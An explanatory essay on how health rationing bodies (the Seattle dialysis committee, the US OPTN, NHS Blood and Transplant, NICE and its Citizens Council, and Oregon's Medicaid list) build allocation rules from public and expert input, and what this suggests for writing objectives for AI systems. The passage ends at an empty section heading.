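# How organ allocation and health rationing bodies turn public and expert input into rules, and what carries over to setting objectives for AI systems

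## Rationing rules as written objectives

Rationing in health care means deciding who gets a treatment when there is not enough for everyone who could benefit. The shortage may be of the treatment itself, as with donated organs, or of money, because a health service that buys an expensive drug has less to spend on everything else. In the United States and the United Kingdom, official bodies now settle many of these questions by published rules, and for decades they have asked patients, clinicians and ordinary citizens to help write them. Building artificial intelligence (AI) systems involves a comparable task, since someone has to state what a system should aim for, and some researchers have begun to look at how the health bodies write their rules.

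Demand for organs exceeds supply. About 100,000 people are on the US transplant list, most of them waiting for a kidney, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026). The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a non-profit that began administering the US transplant network in 1986, reported a record 49,064 transplants in 2025 in *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* (2026). In 2024, 70,600 people joined the lists and surgeons carried out 46,750 transplants, according to Hart, Schladt and Snyder's *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*. A lack of donors doesn't explain the whole gap, since 29.3% of the kidneys recovered that year were never transplanted. In the UK, 463 people died on the active list in the year to March 2025, and another 911 were removed from it, mostly because they had become too ill, according to NHS Blood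 and Transplant's *Summary of donor and transplant activity*.

### Choosing patients case by case

The best-known attempt to ration without a written rule took place in Seattle, where the physician Belding Scribner had made long-term dialysis possible in 1960. The city's dialysis centre opened in January 1962 with three machines and room for about nine patients (Sanford, 2011, *What Scribner Wrought*). The county medical society appointed seven anonymous, unpaid citizens (a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon) to choose among people whom doctors had already found medically suitable. A doctor who briefed them told Alexander (1962), whose *Life* magazine article made the committee famous, that "there were no guidelines, they were on their own". They drew up their own list of factors, which included age, sex, marital status, income, net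 worth, education and future potential. In a meeting that Alexander pieced together from members' memories, they had two places for five candidates. The housewife pointed out that a chemist and an accountant had the best education, and so perhaps the most to offer society. The banker, in Sanford's retelling, thought the committee might rule out the same two men because they had already provided for their families. The surgeon took another man's church work as a sign of character. That man and an aircraft worker with six children got the two places. In an influential 1967 law review article, David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier attacked the process as middle-class prejudice and argued that any of the alternatives they had considered would be better than ad hoc comparisons of social worth.

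The members had written down their factors, but not whether each one counted for or against a candidate, or how much. Education and a good income could therefore help a candidate at one moment and hurt him the next, and outsiders had no rule to inspect or dispute. Selection stopped in 1971, when state money, insurance and donations covered every medically eligible patient referred to the centre. A year later Congress extended Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, to most Americans with permanent kidney failure.

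That made money, rather than machines, the scarce resource. By Sanford's figures, the kidney programme grew from about 16,000 patients and $229 million in 1974 to 437,000 patients and $23.9 billion in 2007 ($5.7 billion in 1974 dollars). The cost is a main reason Congress has hesitated to do the same for other diseases.

### The bodies that write the rules now

In the US, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes organ allocation policy, with a separate committee for each organ. A federal regulation called the Final Rule, in effect since March 2000, requires the allocation to be equitable. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency, oversees the OPTN and can direct it. In August 2024, HRSA sent the OPTN a "critical comment" letter, and it later directed the OPTN to define when an organ has gone to someone out of sequence. Hart and colleagues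 counted 167,230 people who were on a US waiting list at some point in 2024, and OPTN policy governed their chances of getting a transplant.

NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) runs organ allocation in the UK. Its waiting list is much shorter, with 8,280 active patients on 31 March 2026. There were 4,602 transplants in the preceding twelve months (NHSBT, *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data*, 2026).

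The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) is England's health technology assessment (HTA) body. It judges whether treatments are worth their cost to the health system. Each decision applies to every National Health Service (NHS) patient in England who has the condition in question, so there is no waiting list to count. POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, reports that NICE has made over 1,500 recommendations since March 2000. NICE reports that it recommends around 70 treatments a year, 91% of those it evaluates.

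### Two kinds of rule

Organ allocation bodies rank patients with a score. When an organ becomes available in the US, the organisation that recovers it enters its details into a national computer system, which lists possible matches in order of priority. The organisation offers the organ to the first patient's transplant team, and if they decline, it moves to the next patient on the list. The score sets only the order of offers, so transplant teams' habits in accepting them also matter a good deal. Syed Ali Husain, a kidney specialist, told ABC News that how quickly patients get a kidney varies roughly 16-fold between centres.

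Some scores are a single prediction. The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), which the US adopted in 2002 and has since revised, estimates how soon a patient will die without a new liver. The original version used three blood measurements: creatinine, which reflects kidney function; bilirubin, which a failing liver does not clear; and INR, which measures how slowly blood clots.

MELD = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 6.43

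Scores range from 6 to 40, and patients with the highest scores come first. Because the formula uses logarithms, doubling a patient's creatinine adds about 6.6 points whatever the starting level, and doubling bilirubin adds about 2.6.

Other scores add up several considerations. Each has a weight, which is the share of the total score it can contribute. Each also has a rating scale, which turns a fact about the patient into a value between 0 and 1. In an invented score with three considerations, the rating scale for waiting time gives 0.2 for each year waited, up to five years. Patient A has waited one year and gets 0.2, while patient B has waited three years and gets 0.6.

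| Consideration | Weight | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 50 | 0.9 × 50 = 45 | 0.5 × 50 = 25 |
| Expected benefit | 30 | 0.4 × 30 = 12 | 0.9 × 30 = 27 |
| Waiting time | 20 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | 0.6 × 20 = 12 |
| Total | 100 | 61 | 64 |

B gets the first offer. If ten points of weight move from expected benefit to urgency, A rises to 66, B falls to 60, and the first offer goes to A, although nothing about either patient has changed.

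NICE judges whether a treatment produces enough health for its price, rather than ranking patients. It measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is one year of life in full health or the equivalent, such as two years at half of full quality. NICE compares each new treatment with the one the NHS already provides. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that patients on the existing treatment live four years at a quality of 0.5, which makes 2 QALYs, at a cost of £10,000. On the new drug they live five years at a quality of 0.7, which makes 3.5 QALYs, at a cost of £55,000. The drug adds 1.5 QALYs for an extra £45,000, or £30,000 per QALY.

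NICE then compares that figure with its cost-effectiveness threshold, the range of cost per QALY within which it normally recommends a treatment. The range is now £25,000 to £35,000, after the government raised it, so the hypothetical drug would probably pass. If patients rated life on the drug at 0.6 instead of 0.7, the gain would shrink to 1 QALY and the cost per QALY would rise to £45,000, which is above the range.

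### The parts of an objective

An objective is what designers build a decision system to achieve or rank by. Separating it into a goal, a proxy for that goal, weights, fixed limits and exceptions helps show that each part involves a choice about values as well as a question of fact, though people often treat some of them as technical matters.

*Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) distinguishes three goals that real institutions pursue: helping whoever is worst off beforehand, whoever will be best off afterwards, or whoever gains the most. Suppose one patient would live one year without a transplant and six years with it, a second would live four years without it and thirteen with it, and a third would live ten years without it and fifteen with it. An institution would choose the first patient if it prioritized the greatest need, the third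 if it prioritized the best outcome, and the second if it prioritized the greatest gain.

The US and the UK rank liver patients differently. MELD ranks by need, so a US patient with a high score can receive a liver ahead of someone who would probably live longer with it. The UK has ranked by expected benefit since 2018, when NHS Blood and Transplant introduced a Transplant Benefit Score that matches each liver to the patient likely to benefit most. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists more life-years and fewer deaths on the waiting list as expected results. Data can show whether that happened, but not whether a country should accept fewer life-years to treat its sickest patients first. One reason to do so, according to Das, is that people who see the sickest passed over come to feel that they too could be abandoned.

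A proxy, a measurable quantity that designers use in place of what people care about, can fail for some groups and not others. Women tend to have less muscle than men and therefore lower creatinine, so MELD gave them fewer points than their illness warranted, and fewer of them got livers. The version of MELD that the OPTN adopted in 2023 adds 1.33 points for female patients. According to early studies reviewed in *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* (Dale, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), the revised score prevents at least 20 waiting-list deaths a year.

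Even choosing the inputs to a prediction is partly a moral decision. The index of donor kidney quality that the OPTN adopted in 2014 counted a kidney from a Black donor as about 20% more likely to fail, all else being equal, based on a statistical pattern with no established biological cause. As a result, more of those kidneys went to waste. When researchers removed race from the index, its c-statistic (the chance that it correctly orders a pair of cases, where 0.5 is guessing) fell only from 0.640 to 0.639. If the drop had been large, someone would have had to decide how much accuracy was worth giving up to leave race out.

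It is easiest to mistake a value choice for a measurement when the choice is a weight. The weights in the MELD formula are statistical estimates. They are ten times the coefficients of a model from 2000 that predicted deaths within three months of a particular liver procedure, so nobody had to decide how much creatinine ought to matter. But the weights of 50, 30 and 20 in the invented score above set how much urgency should count against benefit, as do the weights in the composite allocation score that now ranks US lung candidates. No data set could supply those.

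Fixed limits are conditions that no score can outweigh. The Seattle committee, for example, rejected children, anyone over 45 and anyone from outside Washington state. The OPTN rules out social worth, citing a "widespread consensus" that certain social aspects of utility should play no part in allocation. *Should We Reject Donated Organs on Moral Grounds*, an interview-based study, disputes the reasoning behind that limit. It argues that if social worth is an unfair basis because it depends partly on luck, then so is a good medical prognosis. The objection shows that using only medical criteria is itself a moral position and needs a defence, though it does not show that social worth should count.

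Formulas handle some cases badly, so rationing bodies make exceptions. Liver cancer can kill a patient whose blood tests still look fairly good, so the OPTN grants such patients extra MELD points. Dale and colleagues cite evidence that patients with these exception points went on to do better after transplant than patients without them, so the correction may be too large. NICE makes an exception for ultra-rare diseases, where it can accept £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY on the ground that medicines for very small groups are hard to develop and test. That difficulty is real, but NICE is making a judgement when it concludes that the NHS should therefore pay up to ten times as much for the same amount of health.

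### Objectives for AI systems

Software that ranks emergency patients for treatment needs the same parts: a goal such as preventing deaths, a proxy such as the predicted risk of death within a month, and a policy for patients whom the prediction fits poorly. Machine learning, in which a program finds its own formula from past cases, can improve the prediction, but people still have to choose the goal. It can also make the rule harder to check. In 2018 researchers built a machine-learning alternative to MELD that produced fewer deaths in every group of patients in simulations. Dale and colleagues report that the OPTN later adopted a revised MELD instead, because outsiders could verify it and understand its formula.

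The term applies more loosely to a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to answer requests in words. Some developers write principles for such a model and train it to follow them. These documents usually set out goals, an order of priority for when goals conflict, and a few things the model must never do, but they seldom contain numerical weights. The text also determines conduct less strictly than in organ allocation. The liver formula returns the same number for the same blood tests every time, whereas training only makes a model more likely to act as the principles require.

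Das argues for studying the older institutions. AI researchers who work on allocation have mostly borrowed their measures of success from economics and computer science, such as total welfare or the welfare of the worst off. Transplant bodies and similar institutions have spent decades on the same kind of problem and often settled on priorities that match neither measure. Das also uses Seattle to warn anyone who plans to learn an objective from people's judgements that a system that copies a committee's decisions will reproduce its prejudices.

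The same paper makes it difficult to treat any of this as precedent. Das draws on the political theorist Jon Elster's work on "local justice", the study of how particular institutions share out particular goods. One premise of that work is that principles which suit one setting do not necessarily suit another. Das's case also concerns only scarce resources. A language model has no waiting list and usually no single good to hand out, so extending the precedent from organ scores to a model's written principles requires a separate argument.

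## Choosing who takes part and what their input can change

The seven citizens in Seattle decided outright who would get dialysis. The bodies that now write rationing rules in the US and the UK don't give a panel of citizens that power. They take input from professionals, patients and the general public, and they have to decide how much each group can change. Input is binding when the people who give it vote on the final rule. It is advisory when they make a formal recommendation that the rule-makers consider but may reject. Often it only informs the rule-makers, who can use it however they like.

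### Patients, professionals and citizens

Professionals can judge whether a trial supports a manufacturer's claims, or how long a donated lung will stay usable in transit, but their training gives them no authority over values. NICE accepts this. Its first chairman, Michael Rawlins, wrote in the foreword to the NICE Citizens Council's *Quality Adjusted Life Years (QALYs) and the severity of illness* (2008) that NICE and its advisory bodies had "no special legitimacy to impose their own social values" on the NHS.

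The case for involving patients differs from the case for involving the public, although health bodies usually group the two as "patient and public involvement". McCoy, Warsh and colleagues (2019), in *Patient and public involvement*, argue that patients should be involved because they know things that nobody else does. Researchers in London, for example, asked men who had had prostate cancer how much the length of a hospital stay, the number of procedures and the side effects of treatment each mattered to them. At NICE's first committee meeting on whether to recommend a treatment, some of the academics and company doctors said they didn't need patients there because they saw patients all the time. In Atkinson and Sheard's history of the institute, *NICE* (2025), a participant who disagreed gives the example of a single mother on benefits who can't drive to hospital three times a week. A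 treatment that works well in a trial may do little for her.

Patients also have a stake in the result, and others can exploit that stake. In 2008 the drug company Roche paid for a cancer charity to commission a report on access to cancer drugs.

By contrast, McCoy and colleagues compare members of the public to jurors, who are useful because they have no personal connection to the case. Nobody is wholly impartial about a health service that they pay for and may one day need, so organisers recruit a mixed group in the hope that its members' biases will not all point the same way. This suggests that patients should describe what a condition is like and the public should help decide how much to spend on it compared with other conditions. An Australian study of publicly funded fertility treatment similarly held separate sessions for women who had had the treatment and citizens who had not.

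### The route of a US allocation rule

In the US, the OPTN committee for the organ in question studies the data on a problem and drafts a policy change. Most of its members work in transplantation, but the Final Rule also requires committees to include transplant candidates, recipients, donors and their families. The OPTN then publishes the draft for public comment, usually in one of two periods each year, and anyone may respond. Committee members also present it at regional meetings, where transplant hospitals and the organisations that recover organs say whether they support it. The committee revises the proposal and sends it to the OPTN's board of directors for a vote. The US health secretary, acting through HRSA, can order the OPTN to revise a policy. In urgent cases the OPTN can change a policy first and consult the public afterwards, as it did in 2017, when it changed the lung rule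 within days of a lawsuit.

Under the Final Rule, transplant surgeons and physicians hold about half the seats on the board. Transplant candidates, recipients, donors and family members hold at least a quarter. The rest go to groups such as organ recovery organisations, hospitals, health charities and the general public. Patients have binding votes, but too few to pass anything without support from the professionals. People who send in comments have no vote, and because they choose whether to comment, their overall opinion is weak evidence of what the country thinks.

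Federal law also rules out some outcomes, however many people want them. The National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 makes it a crime to buy or sell organs for transplantation. It also provided for the OPTN and requires the national system to match organs to patients by "established medical criteria", which leaves little room for judgements like the Seattle committee's about a candidate's church work. The Final Rule adds that allocation policies must rest on sound medical judgement, seek the best use of donated organs, aim to avoid wasted organs and futile transplants, and promote patients' access to transplantation. Policies may not depend on where a candidate lives or is listed, except to the extent that these other requirements make it necessary.

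These fixed limits on the US system leave a good deal open. Neither the act nor the Final Rule sets how much weight to give the sickest candidates relative to those likely to live longest, so the committee and the board have to decide.

### The NICE Citizens Council

NICE gave patients and citizens different jobs. From the start, it put two lay members on each committee that appraised treatments, where they took part in decisions about particular drugs. The first four lay members were chief executives of patient groups or other charities. NICE set up the Citizens Council in 2002 to consider general questions of value.

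The idea came from the citizens' jury, in which a small group of ordinary people hears evidence on a public question, discusses it and gives a verdict. British think tanks piloted juries on health policy in the 1990s, usually with 12 to 15 members. By 2000 NICE was turning down drugs for flu, multiple sclerosis and Alzheimer's disease, and ministers were getting nervous. Chris Ham, who ran the health department's strategy unit, asked whether the public understood why the country needed NICE.

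NICE made its own version larger and permanent, but did not let it judge individual drugs. Peter Littlejohns, its clinical director, told Atkinson and Sheard that NICE could not have people "second-guessing" its committees. Norman Daniels, a philosopher whose work on fair procedures had influenced NICE, objected that the public was not truly deliberating unless it dealt with individual decisions. NICE kept the restriction, so the Council could say whether age should matter in general but not whether the NHS should buy a particular drug for dementia.

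In August 2002 NICE advertised in eight national and more than 70 regional newspapers for people to fill 30 places on the Council. About 35,000 people enquired and 4,437 completed an application. A health minister told Parliament (Hansard (2002)) that a contractor, Vision 21, combined random selection with telephone interviews so that the members would match the population in age, social circumstances, ethnic background, region and disability. One of the contractor's founders later compared the job to running "some bizarre casting agency". NICE barred doctors, nurses and representatives of patient groups, and paid the members for their time. The head of the Patients Association told the BMJ (2002) that the Council was a token gesture, and the Conservative health spokesman called it a fig leaf.

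Members served for three years, and a third retired each year. They first met twice a year for three days, but by 2016 NICE described a single two-day meeting. They heard from and questioned NICE staff and outside experts, talked in small groups and filled in questionnaires that tracked how their opinions changed. They usually finished with a vote. NICE published the report for comment, and the board then decided how to use the findings, as NICE's chairman explained in a presentation (Haslam, 2016, *The NICE Citizens Council and the role of social value judgements*).

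In 2003 NICE asked whether there were circumstances in which it should take a patient's age into account. In May, about half the members thought there were. A significant minority thought age should never count, and others refused to answer yes or no because they feared any exception would become an excuse for withholding treatment. The interim report contained "few black or white answers" (HSJ, 2003). Members asked NICE to clarify the question over the summer, and in November it asked them the narrower question of whether it should be more generous about value for money for some age groups than for others.

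This time the NICE Citizens Council (2003) gave answers that a committee could use. Twenty-two members accepted age as a factor in cost-effectiveness where it indicated a patient's likely risk, and 25 would favour an age group that was more likely to benefit. But 22 rejected favouring people for the social roles they have at a certain age, and 21 rejected favouring those who have had less chance to experience life. The economist Alan Williams had argued to them in person that fairness over whole lifetimes required discriminating against the old, and he reckoned he had convinced about a third. Most members accepted age as evidence about what a treatment would do, but not as a measure of what a patient deserved. NICE adopted much the same position in its own principles.

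NICE asked about the trade-off between equity and efficiency at least twice. In June 2006, members chose between improving the health of the whole population, even if the gap between social groups widened, and concentrating on the most disadvantaged, even if that did little for average health. Fifteen chose the disadvantaged, ten chose the whole population and one could not decide, according to Watts (2006), in *Inequalities in Health*. Members had leaned the other way in an exercise on the first morning, when each had three credits to divide among seven health programmes, including drug education and free smoke alarms. Most backed whatever they thought would work best overall, and only five said afterwards that they had been trying to reduce inequality.

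In 2014 NICE asked a more open-ended question about which values it should consider when equity and efficiency conflict. The members listed 15, including dignity, fairness, honesty and maximising total benefit. The NICE Citizens Council's *What are the societal values that need to be considered* (2014) reports that they "found it difficult to define" how these should influence the trade-off. By listing both fairness and maximum benefit, the members restated the conflict they had met to discuss. The 2006 question got a more useful answer, largely because it required members to choose.

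### What the board did with the answers

The board didn't have to follow the Council, and on one important question NICE eventually did the opposite of what the Council recommended. At the 2008 meeting on severity, members voted 24 to 2 that NICE should take the severity of a disease into account. All 24 wanted its committees to do this by judgement, rather than by building severity into the QALY or using any other "mathematical or other formulaic approach", because a more complicated calculation would be harder for the public to follow. In 2022, after the Council had stopped meeting, NICE introduced a severity modifier, which it describes as an algorithm, that gives more weight to health gains from treatments for severe conditions. In 2025 it asked a new group of 23 people what they thought about weighting severity.

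Other advice did enter the rules. In 2006 the members wanted NICE to improve health for everyone in a way that "offers particular benefit to the most disadvantaged". NICE's current principles, published in 2020, call for strategies that improve health overall "while offering particular benefit to the most disadvantaged". But neither version indicates how much total health NICE should give up to help the disadvantaged.

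Tony Culyer, a health economist who sat on the board, told Atkinson and Sheard that the Council's main success was to reassure the board. "I don't think we ever changed very much, if anything," he said of the board's decisions, and he added that the Council was very expensive. Nicholas Timmins, then a *Financial Times* journalist, thought it useful for testing whether principles that clever people had agreed among themselves would be acceptable to the public. They may both be right, since such a test is worth having even if the public usually accepts the principles, provided that a rejection would make a difference to the board's decisions. Culyer's account gives little sign that it would have.

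Some staff further down resisted as well. According to Littlejohns, some of those who ran drug appraisals thought cost-effectiveness was the only value that mattered and did not want to take "woolly social values" into account. Brian Brown, a plumber who served on the Council from 2002 to 2006, wrote afterwards that NICE was still struggling to decide what to do with the Council's output.

### Inside the meetings

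NICE commissioned an outside evaluation that recorded the Council's work in unusual detail. Celia Davies and colleagues at the Open University followed the Council for about two years and published their findings as *Citizens at the Centre* (2006). They attended the first four meetings, observed how NICE and Vision 21 prepared and ran them, interviewed members and tracked who spoke. They calculated that the Council cost just under £470,000 between 2002 and 2004.

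The researchers found that NICE's staff did much to shape the discussion before the members arrived. *Setting up a Citizens Council* explains that NICE already had ways of consulting patients, clinicians and companies, and designed the Council and the kind of question it would get to fit around them. That left the members with very broad questions, the first being what NICE should take into account when making decisions about clinical need. On the second morning of that meeting, in Salford, the members threw out the facilitators and tried to work out their task for themselves. NICE later cited this as proof of their independence. The researchers doubted that a citizens' jury, however well run, could tell NICE what it wanted to know.

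Members could question witnesses, send back an unclear question and push for a topic they wanted to discuss. They pushed for the QALY before NICE put it on the agenda in 2008. They could not comment on a particular drug or make the board act, and NICE chose the final list of topics.

The researchers also found that representative membership did not guarantee an equal hearing. At one meeting a member complained that people "use ethnic minorities, disabilities when it suits them", and most of the group clapped loudly. The facilitators put off discussing it. The four black and minority ethnic members spoke significantly less than the Council average. Ela Pathak-Sen, who managed the project for NICE, defended uncomfortable conversations as the only way to find out how people really think. Four people at four meetings are too few to establish why they spoke less. But NICE had recruited by demographic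 group so that the Council would reflect the whole population, and it lost part of that benefit if some members kept quiet.

Members tended to behave like students with expert witnesses, and the meeting on severity shows why that might matter. A technical adviser to NICE taught the session on QALYs and said the measure already takes some account of severity. The members later gave this as a main reason for not changing the QALY, although an outside economist, John Cairns, had told them that extra weight for severity would not necessarily count it twice. They still questioned NICE's methods, however. When each of them filled in the questionnaire that NICE uses to measure quality of life, a cheerful member who used a wheelchair got a score below zero, meaning worse than death. The Council called for a thorough review of the questionnaire.

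The book's assessment of the first four reports is mixed. Members enjoyed the work, and several looked for other ways to take part in public life. NICE was unsure at first what to do with the reports but found ways to use them. However, the chapter *Reframing citizen deliberation* says that anyone who turned to them for an account of ordinary citizens' values, "set out and reconciled through deliberative reasoning", would be disappointed.

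### From social value judgements to principles

The Council's conclusions reached NICE's committees through *Social value judgements*, a document written by the board and first published in 2005. The board also drew on government policy, research, public consultation and its members' own experience. The first edition contained 13 principles (Charlton, 2019, *NICE and Fair?*), which the second edition replaced with eight in 2008. One of the eight was that costs and benefits alone should not settle a decision, and another was that NICE should consider reducing health inequalities. Those writing guidance had to state and explain any departure from the principles.

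In January 2020 NICE replaced the document with a shorter set of principles. NICE said it did this because its work had expanded. It had designed the original for decisions about new technologies, but it now also advised local councils and social care providers, and it wanted a statement of the principles common to all its guidance. It added that much of the old content had moved into its methods manuals.

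*Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles* (Charlton 2021) compared the old and new texts, sorting their contents into procedure (how NICE decides), substance (the grounds on which it decides) and background. Procedure grew from 15% of the 2008 edition to 45% of the new document, while substance shrank from 50% to 32%. Over the same years, NICE's actual methods moved the other way, gaining more fixed rules about whose health counts for more. The new text omits the 2009 rule that let NICE pay up to about £50,000 per QALY for drugs that extend life in terminal illness. A draft had referred to the rule, but NICE removed the reference. NICE also assured people who commented on the draft that the final version would give its standard threshold of £20,000 to £30,000, but it printed only the lower figure.

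The percentages are the weaker part of the case because they depend on how one researcher classified each passage, and a document can be mostly about procedure and still be clear. The omissions are harder to defend. NICE can reply that its published manuals contain the missing rules, but Charlton argues that the manuals also have gaps and are hard for outsiders to use. In her view, NICE falls short of its own standard, since it bases its claim to fairness partly on making its reasons public.

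In *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* (2021), Charlton makes a similar complaint about the "rule of rescue", the urge to save an identifiable person in danger whatever the cost. NICE states in its principles that it cannot apply this rule. Yet by early 2021 its programme for very rare diseases had assessed 13 drugs, many of them for small groups of people facing early death, and had recommended all 13 under a far higher cost limit than usual. Charlton doubts that the rule motivates NICE, but she objects that NICE has never fully explained what does.

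Charlton and Weale (2021), in *Exorcising the positivist ghost in the priority-setting machine*, criticise the term "social value judgement". They trace it to a period when economists were influenced by logical positivism, a philosophy that treated moral claims as expressions of attitude rather than things people could establish by reasoning. On that view, experts work out the facts and then add the public's values from outside. Charlton and Weale think this is too simple to describe what NICE does, and suggest "practical public reasoning", in which people reflect on which principles of action fit together. If values are attitudes, NICE needs only to record a Council vote of 15 to 10, but if they are open to argument, it also needs to know why members disagreed and whether their reasons hold up.

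### From a standing council to commissioned dialogues

NICE never formally abolished the Council. Atkinson and Sheard date its last meeting to 2014, although NICE's list of the Council's reports includes one from November 2015. By about 2019 NICE had removed the Council from its website. Atkinson and Sheard could not find a clear reason why it ended. Littlejohns thought there were "only so many general issues you can explore", while Culyer believed plenty of interesting ones remained. Key staff had left, and governments had lost interest in citizens' juries.

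Its successor, NICE Listens, began in 2019. For each topic, NICE hires an outside research company, which recruits a new group of people, gives them time to learn and talk with experts, and helps them write recommendations for NICE's executives and board.

| Year | Topic | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Health inequalities | 28 |
| 2022 | Environmental sustainability | 23 |
| 2023 | Which topics NICE should give priority | 56 |
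| 2025 | Severity of disease | 23 |

Under the new arrangement, outside experts run NICE's dialogues so that the process is "as balanced and independent as possible", and participants can raise views that specialists might miss. NICE also chooses topics to meet the immediate needs of its staff, board and partners, which deals with the complaint that the Council's questions were too general. The 2023 dialogue, for example, informed a framework that NICE now uses to choose subjects for guidance.

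Baker, Mason and colleagues (2021) note in *Public values and plurality in health priority setting* that critics saw the changes around 2020 as weakening NICE's commitment to social values. The paper also describes a difficulty that affects both models. People can only listen and reason together in small groups, and a small group may miss some points of view by chance, so a group of 23 or 30 people cannot establish what the English public thinks.

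The new model reduces the risk that members come to see things as NICE does, which had worried NICE from the beginning. But Council members had time to learn how the QALY worked, grow suspicious of it and ask for a meeting about it. A group that disbands after a few workshops has less chance to do that, or to ask what became of its advice.

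## Asking people what they value

Rationing bodies can ask people what they value at public meetings, where anyone may speak, or in small-group deliberations, as NICE has done since it set up the Citizens Council. They can also run stated-preference surveys, which infer how much people value things from their choices between hypothetical options. Of these methods, only surveys directly supply the numbers that a score or cost limit needs. Oregon combined public meetings with a survey around 1990, but its officials refused to use the list produced from the numbers.

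### Oregon's meetings and telephone survey

In 1987 Oregon's legislature stopped covering organ transplants under Medicaid, the joint federal and state programme that pays for poor people's health care. That December Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia who needed a bone marrow transplant, died. John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor and president of the state senate, argued that thousands of poor Oregonians lacked even basic care, and he did not campaign to restore transplant coverage. In 1989 he steered a law through the legislature that would cover more people for fewer services (Bodenheimer 1997, *The Oregon Health Plan*). A commission of five doctors, a public health nurse, a social worker and four consumer representatives would rank medical services from most to least important. The legislature would then decide how far down the list the state could afford to go, but could not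 change the order.

The law required the commission to involve the public. Most of what we know about how it did so comes from a 1992 evaluation by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Terdal (2024) attached to *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, testimony to Oregon's legislature. About 275 people spoke at 12 public hearings. Roughly a third were health care providers or administrators, including massage therapists and midwives, and many of the rest advocated for a particular group or service. The speakers named many services as high priority but very few as low priority.

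In early 1990 trained volunteers ran 47 community meetings, which drew about 1,000 people in total and as few as seven at a time. Participants watched a slide show, answered a questionnaire and sorted nine kinds of care into essential, very important and important. Nobody tabulated how they sorted them. The organisers instead reported 13 values that had come up in discussion, such as prevention, equity, compassion and personal responsibility. Some of these conflict. Participants wanted everyone to have equal access to adequate care, but if the state had to ration, they also wanted illnesses related to lifestyle to get low priority. The commissioners had to decide which mattered more.

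Meetings like these cost little, but the people who come are seldom typical. About two thirds of attendees worked in health care, and about two thirds had college degrees. Only 5% were on Medicaid, the programme whose benefits the list would determine.

The telephone survey reached a better cross-section but took much more work. Interviewers made about 4,500 calls to complete 1,001 interviews of 30 to 40 minutes each, according to OTA's appendix, *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*. The interviews alone took at least 500 hours. Respondents rated six limitations, such as needing a wheelchair, and 23 symptoms on a scale from 0 ("as bad as death") to 100 (good health), and had to imagine that each problem was permanent. The commission turned the average ratings into deductions from a perfect score of 1. The deduction was 0.055 for wearing glasses, 0.297 for an itchy rash over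 large areas of the body, and 0.373 for using a walker or a self-propelled wheelchair. It was 0.372 for a bad burn over large areas of the body and 0.370 for stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea.

### Why the first formula failed

The commission paired each condition with a treatment and ranked the pairs by their cost per QALY:

cost per QALY = C ÷ (NB × D)

C is the treatment's cost, D is the number of years its effects last, and NB is its net benefit, the average improvement in quality of life. To find the net benefit, groups of doctors estimated how likely patients were to be healthy, ill in various ways or dead five years later, with and without treatment. The commission then multiplied each probability by that outcome's value from the survey. In OTA's example, children with chronic ear infections had an average quality of life of 0.721 without surgery and 0.962 with it, a net benefit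 of 0.241. The surgery cost $1,500 and its effects lasted 69 years, so each QALY cost 1,500 ÷ (0.241 × 69), or about $90.

*Cost-Effectiveness Articles*, a set of university lecture notes (Baker, 1999), gives the cost of appendix removal as $122 per QALY on the same formula, so the ear operation scored better.

The first list became public in May 1990 and ranked about 2,000 procedures, according to *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services* (Perry and Hotze, 2011). Capping a tooth with exposed pulp ranked nearly as high as surgery for ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo grows outside the womb and can kill the mother. Treatment for teeth pushed out of line by thumb-sucking ranked above treatments for very serious illnesses. Accounts have grown more dramatic over time, and in Perry and Hotze's version the state might have paid for tooth caps but not for emergency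 appendicitis surgery. *Priority setting in health care*, a review of eight countries, attributes the end of the first method to public outcry. But the ranking also conflicted substantially with the judgement of every commissioner, doctor or not, according to *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* by DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the plan.

Part of the trouble was that a cost per QALY does not show how much each patient gains. A cheap treatment with a tiny benefit can have the same ratio as an expensive one that saves a life. The physician David Eddy defended the list on this point. As Baker summarises his argument, the choice was between one operation for ectopic pregnancy and caps for 105 broken teeth, and some critics had ignored the cost. He also pointed out that a cost-effectiveness analysis would be useless if it could only confirm what people already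 thought. Both points are fair, but someone can understand the arithmetic and still deny that any number of capped teeth is worth as much as a woman's life. DiPrete and Coffman concluded that the formula could measure the cost of remedying a condition but not the importance of treating it. Charlton cites the episode as evidence that the rule of rescue is hard to keep out of health policy.

The survey made this worse because it asked for ratings rather than choices. On its scale, curing four people of a lifelong rash (4 × 0.297 = 1.19) counts for more than saving one person from death and giving them the same number of years in perfect health. Probably few of the people who rated a rash at about 70 out of 100 meant that. They had rated how bad a rash would be without being asked how many rashes were as bad as a death. Researchers already had a technique for eliciting such comparisons, but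 OTA's appendix notes that they seldom used it and that it was "offensive to some". More than a third of the responses to Oregon's survey were also inconsistent.

Some of the other inputs were poor. For the ear operation, the doctors' estimates implied that 15% of children would be dead within five years without surgery and 1% with it. Those death rates are implausible for an ear infection, and more than half of the calculated benefit depends on them. *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared the state's lists with published estimates of cost-effectiveness. The correlation for the 1990 list was −0.08, or almost no relationship. Oregon is therefore weaker evidence against cost-effectiveness analysis than its reputation suggests, because the unpopular list did not follow published estimates of cost-effectiveness. Better data would not have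 removed the objection about the teeth, though.

### Reworking the list by hand

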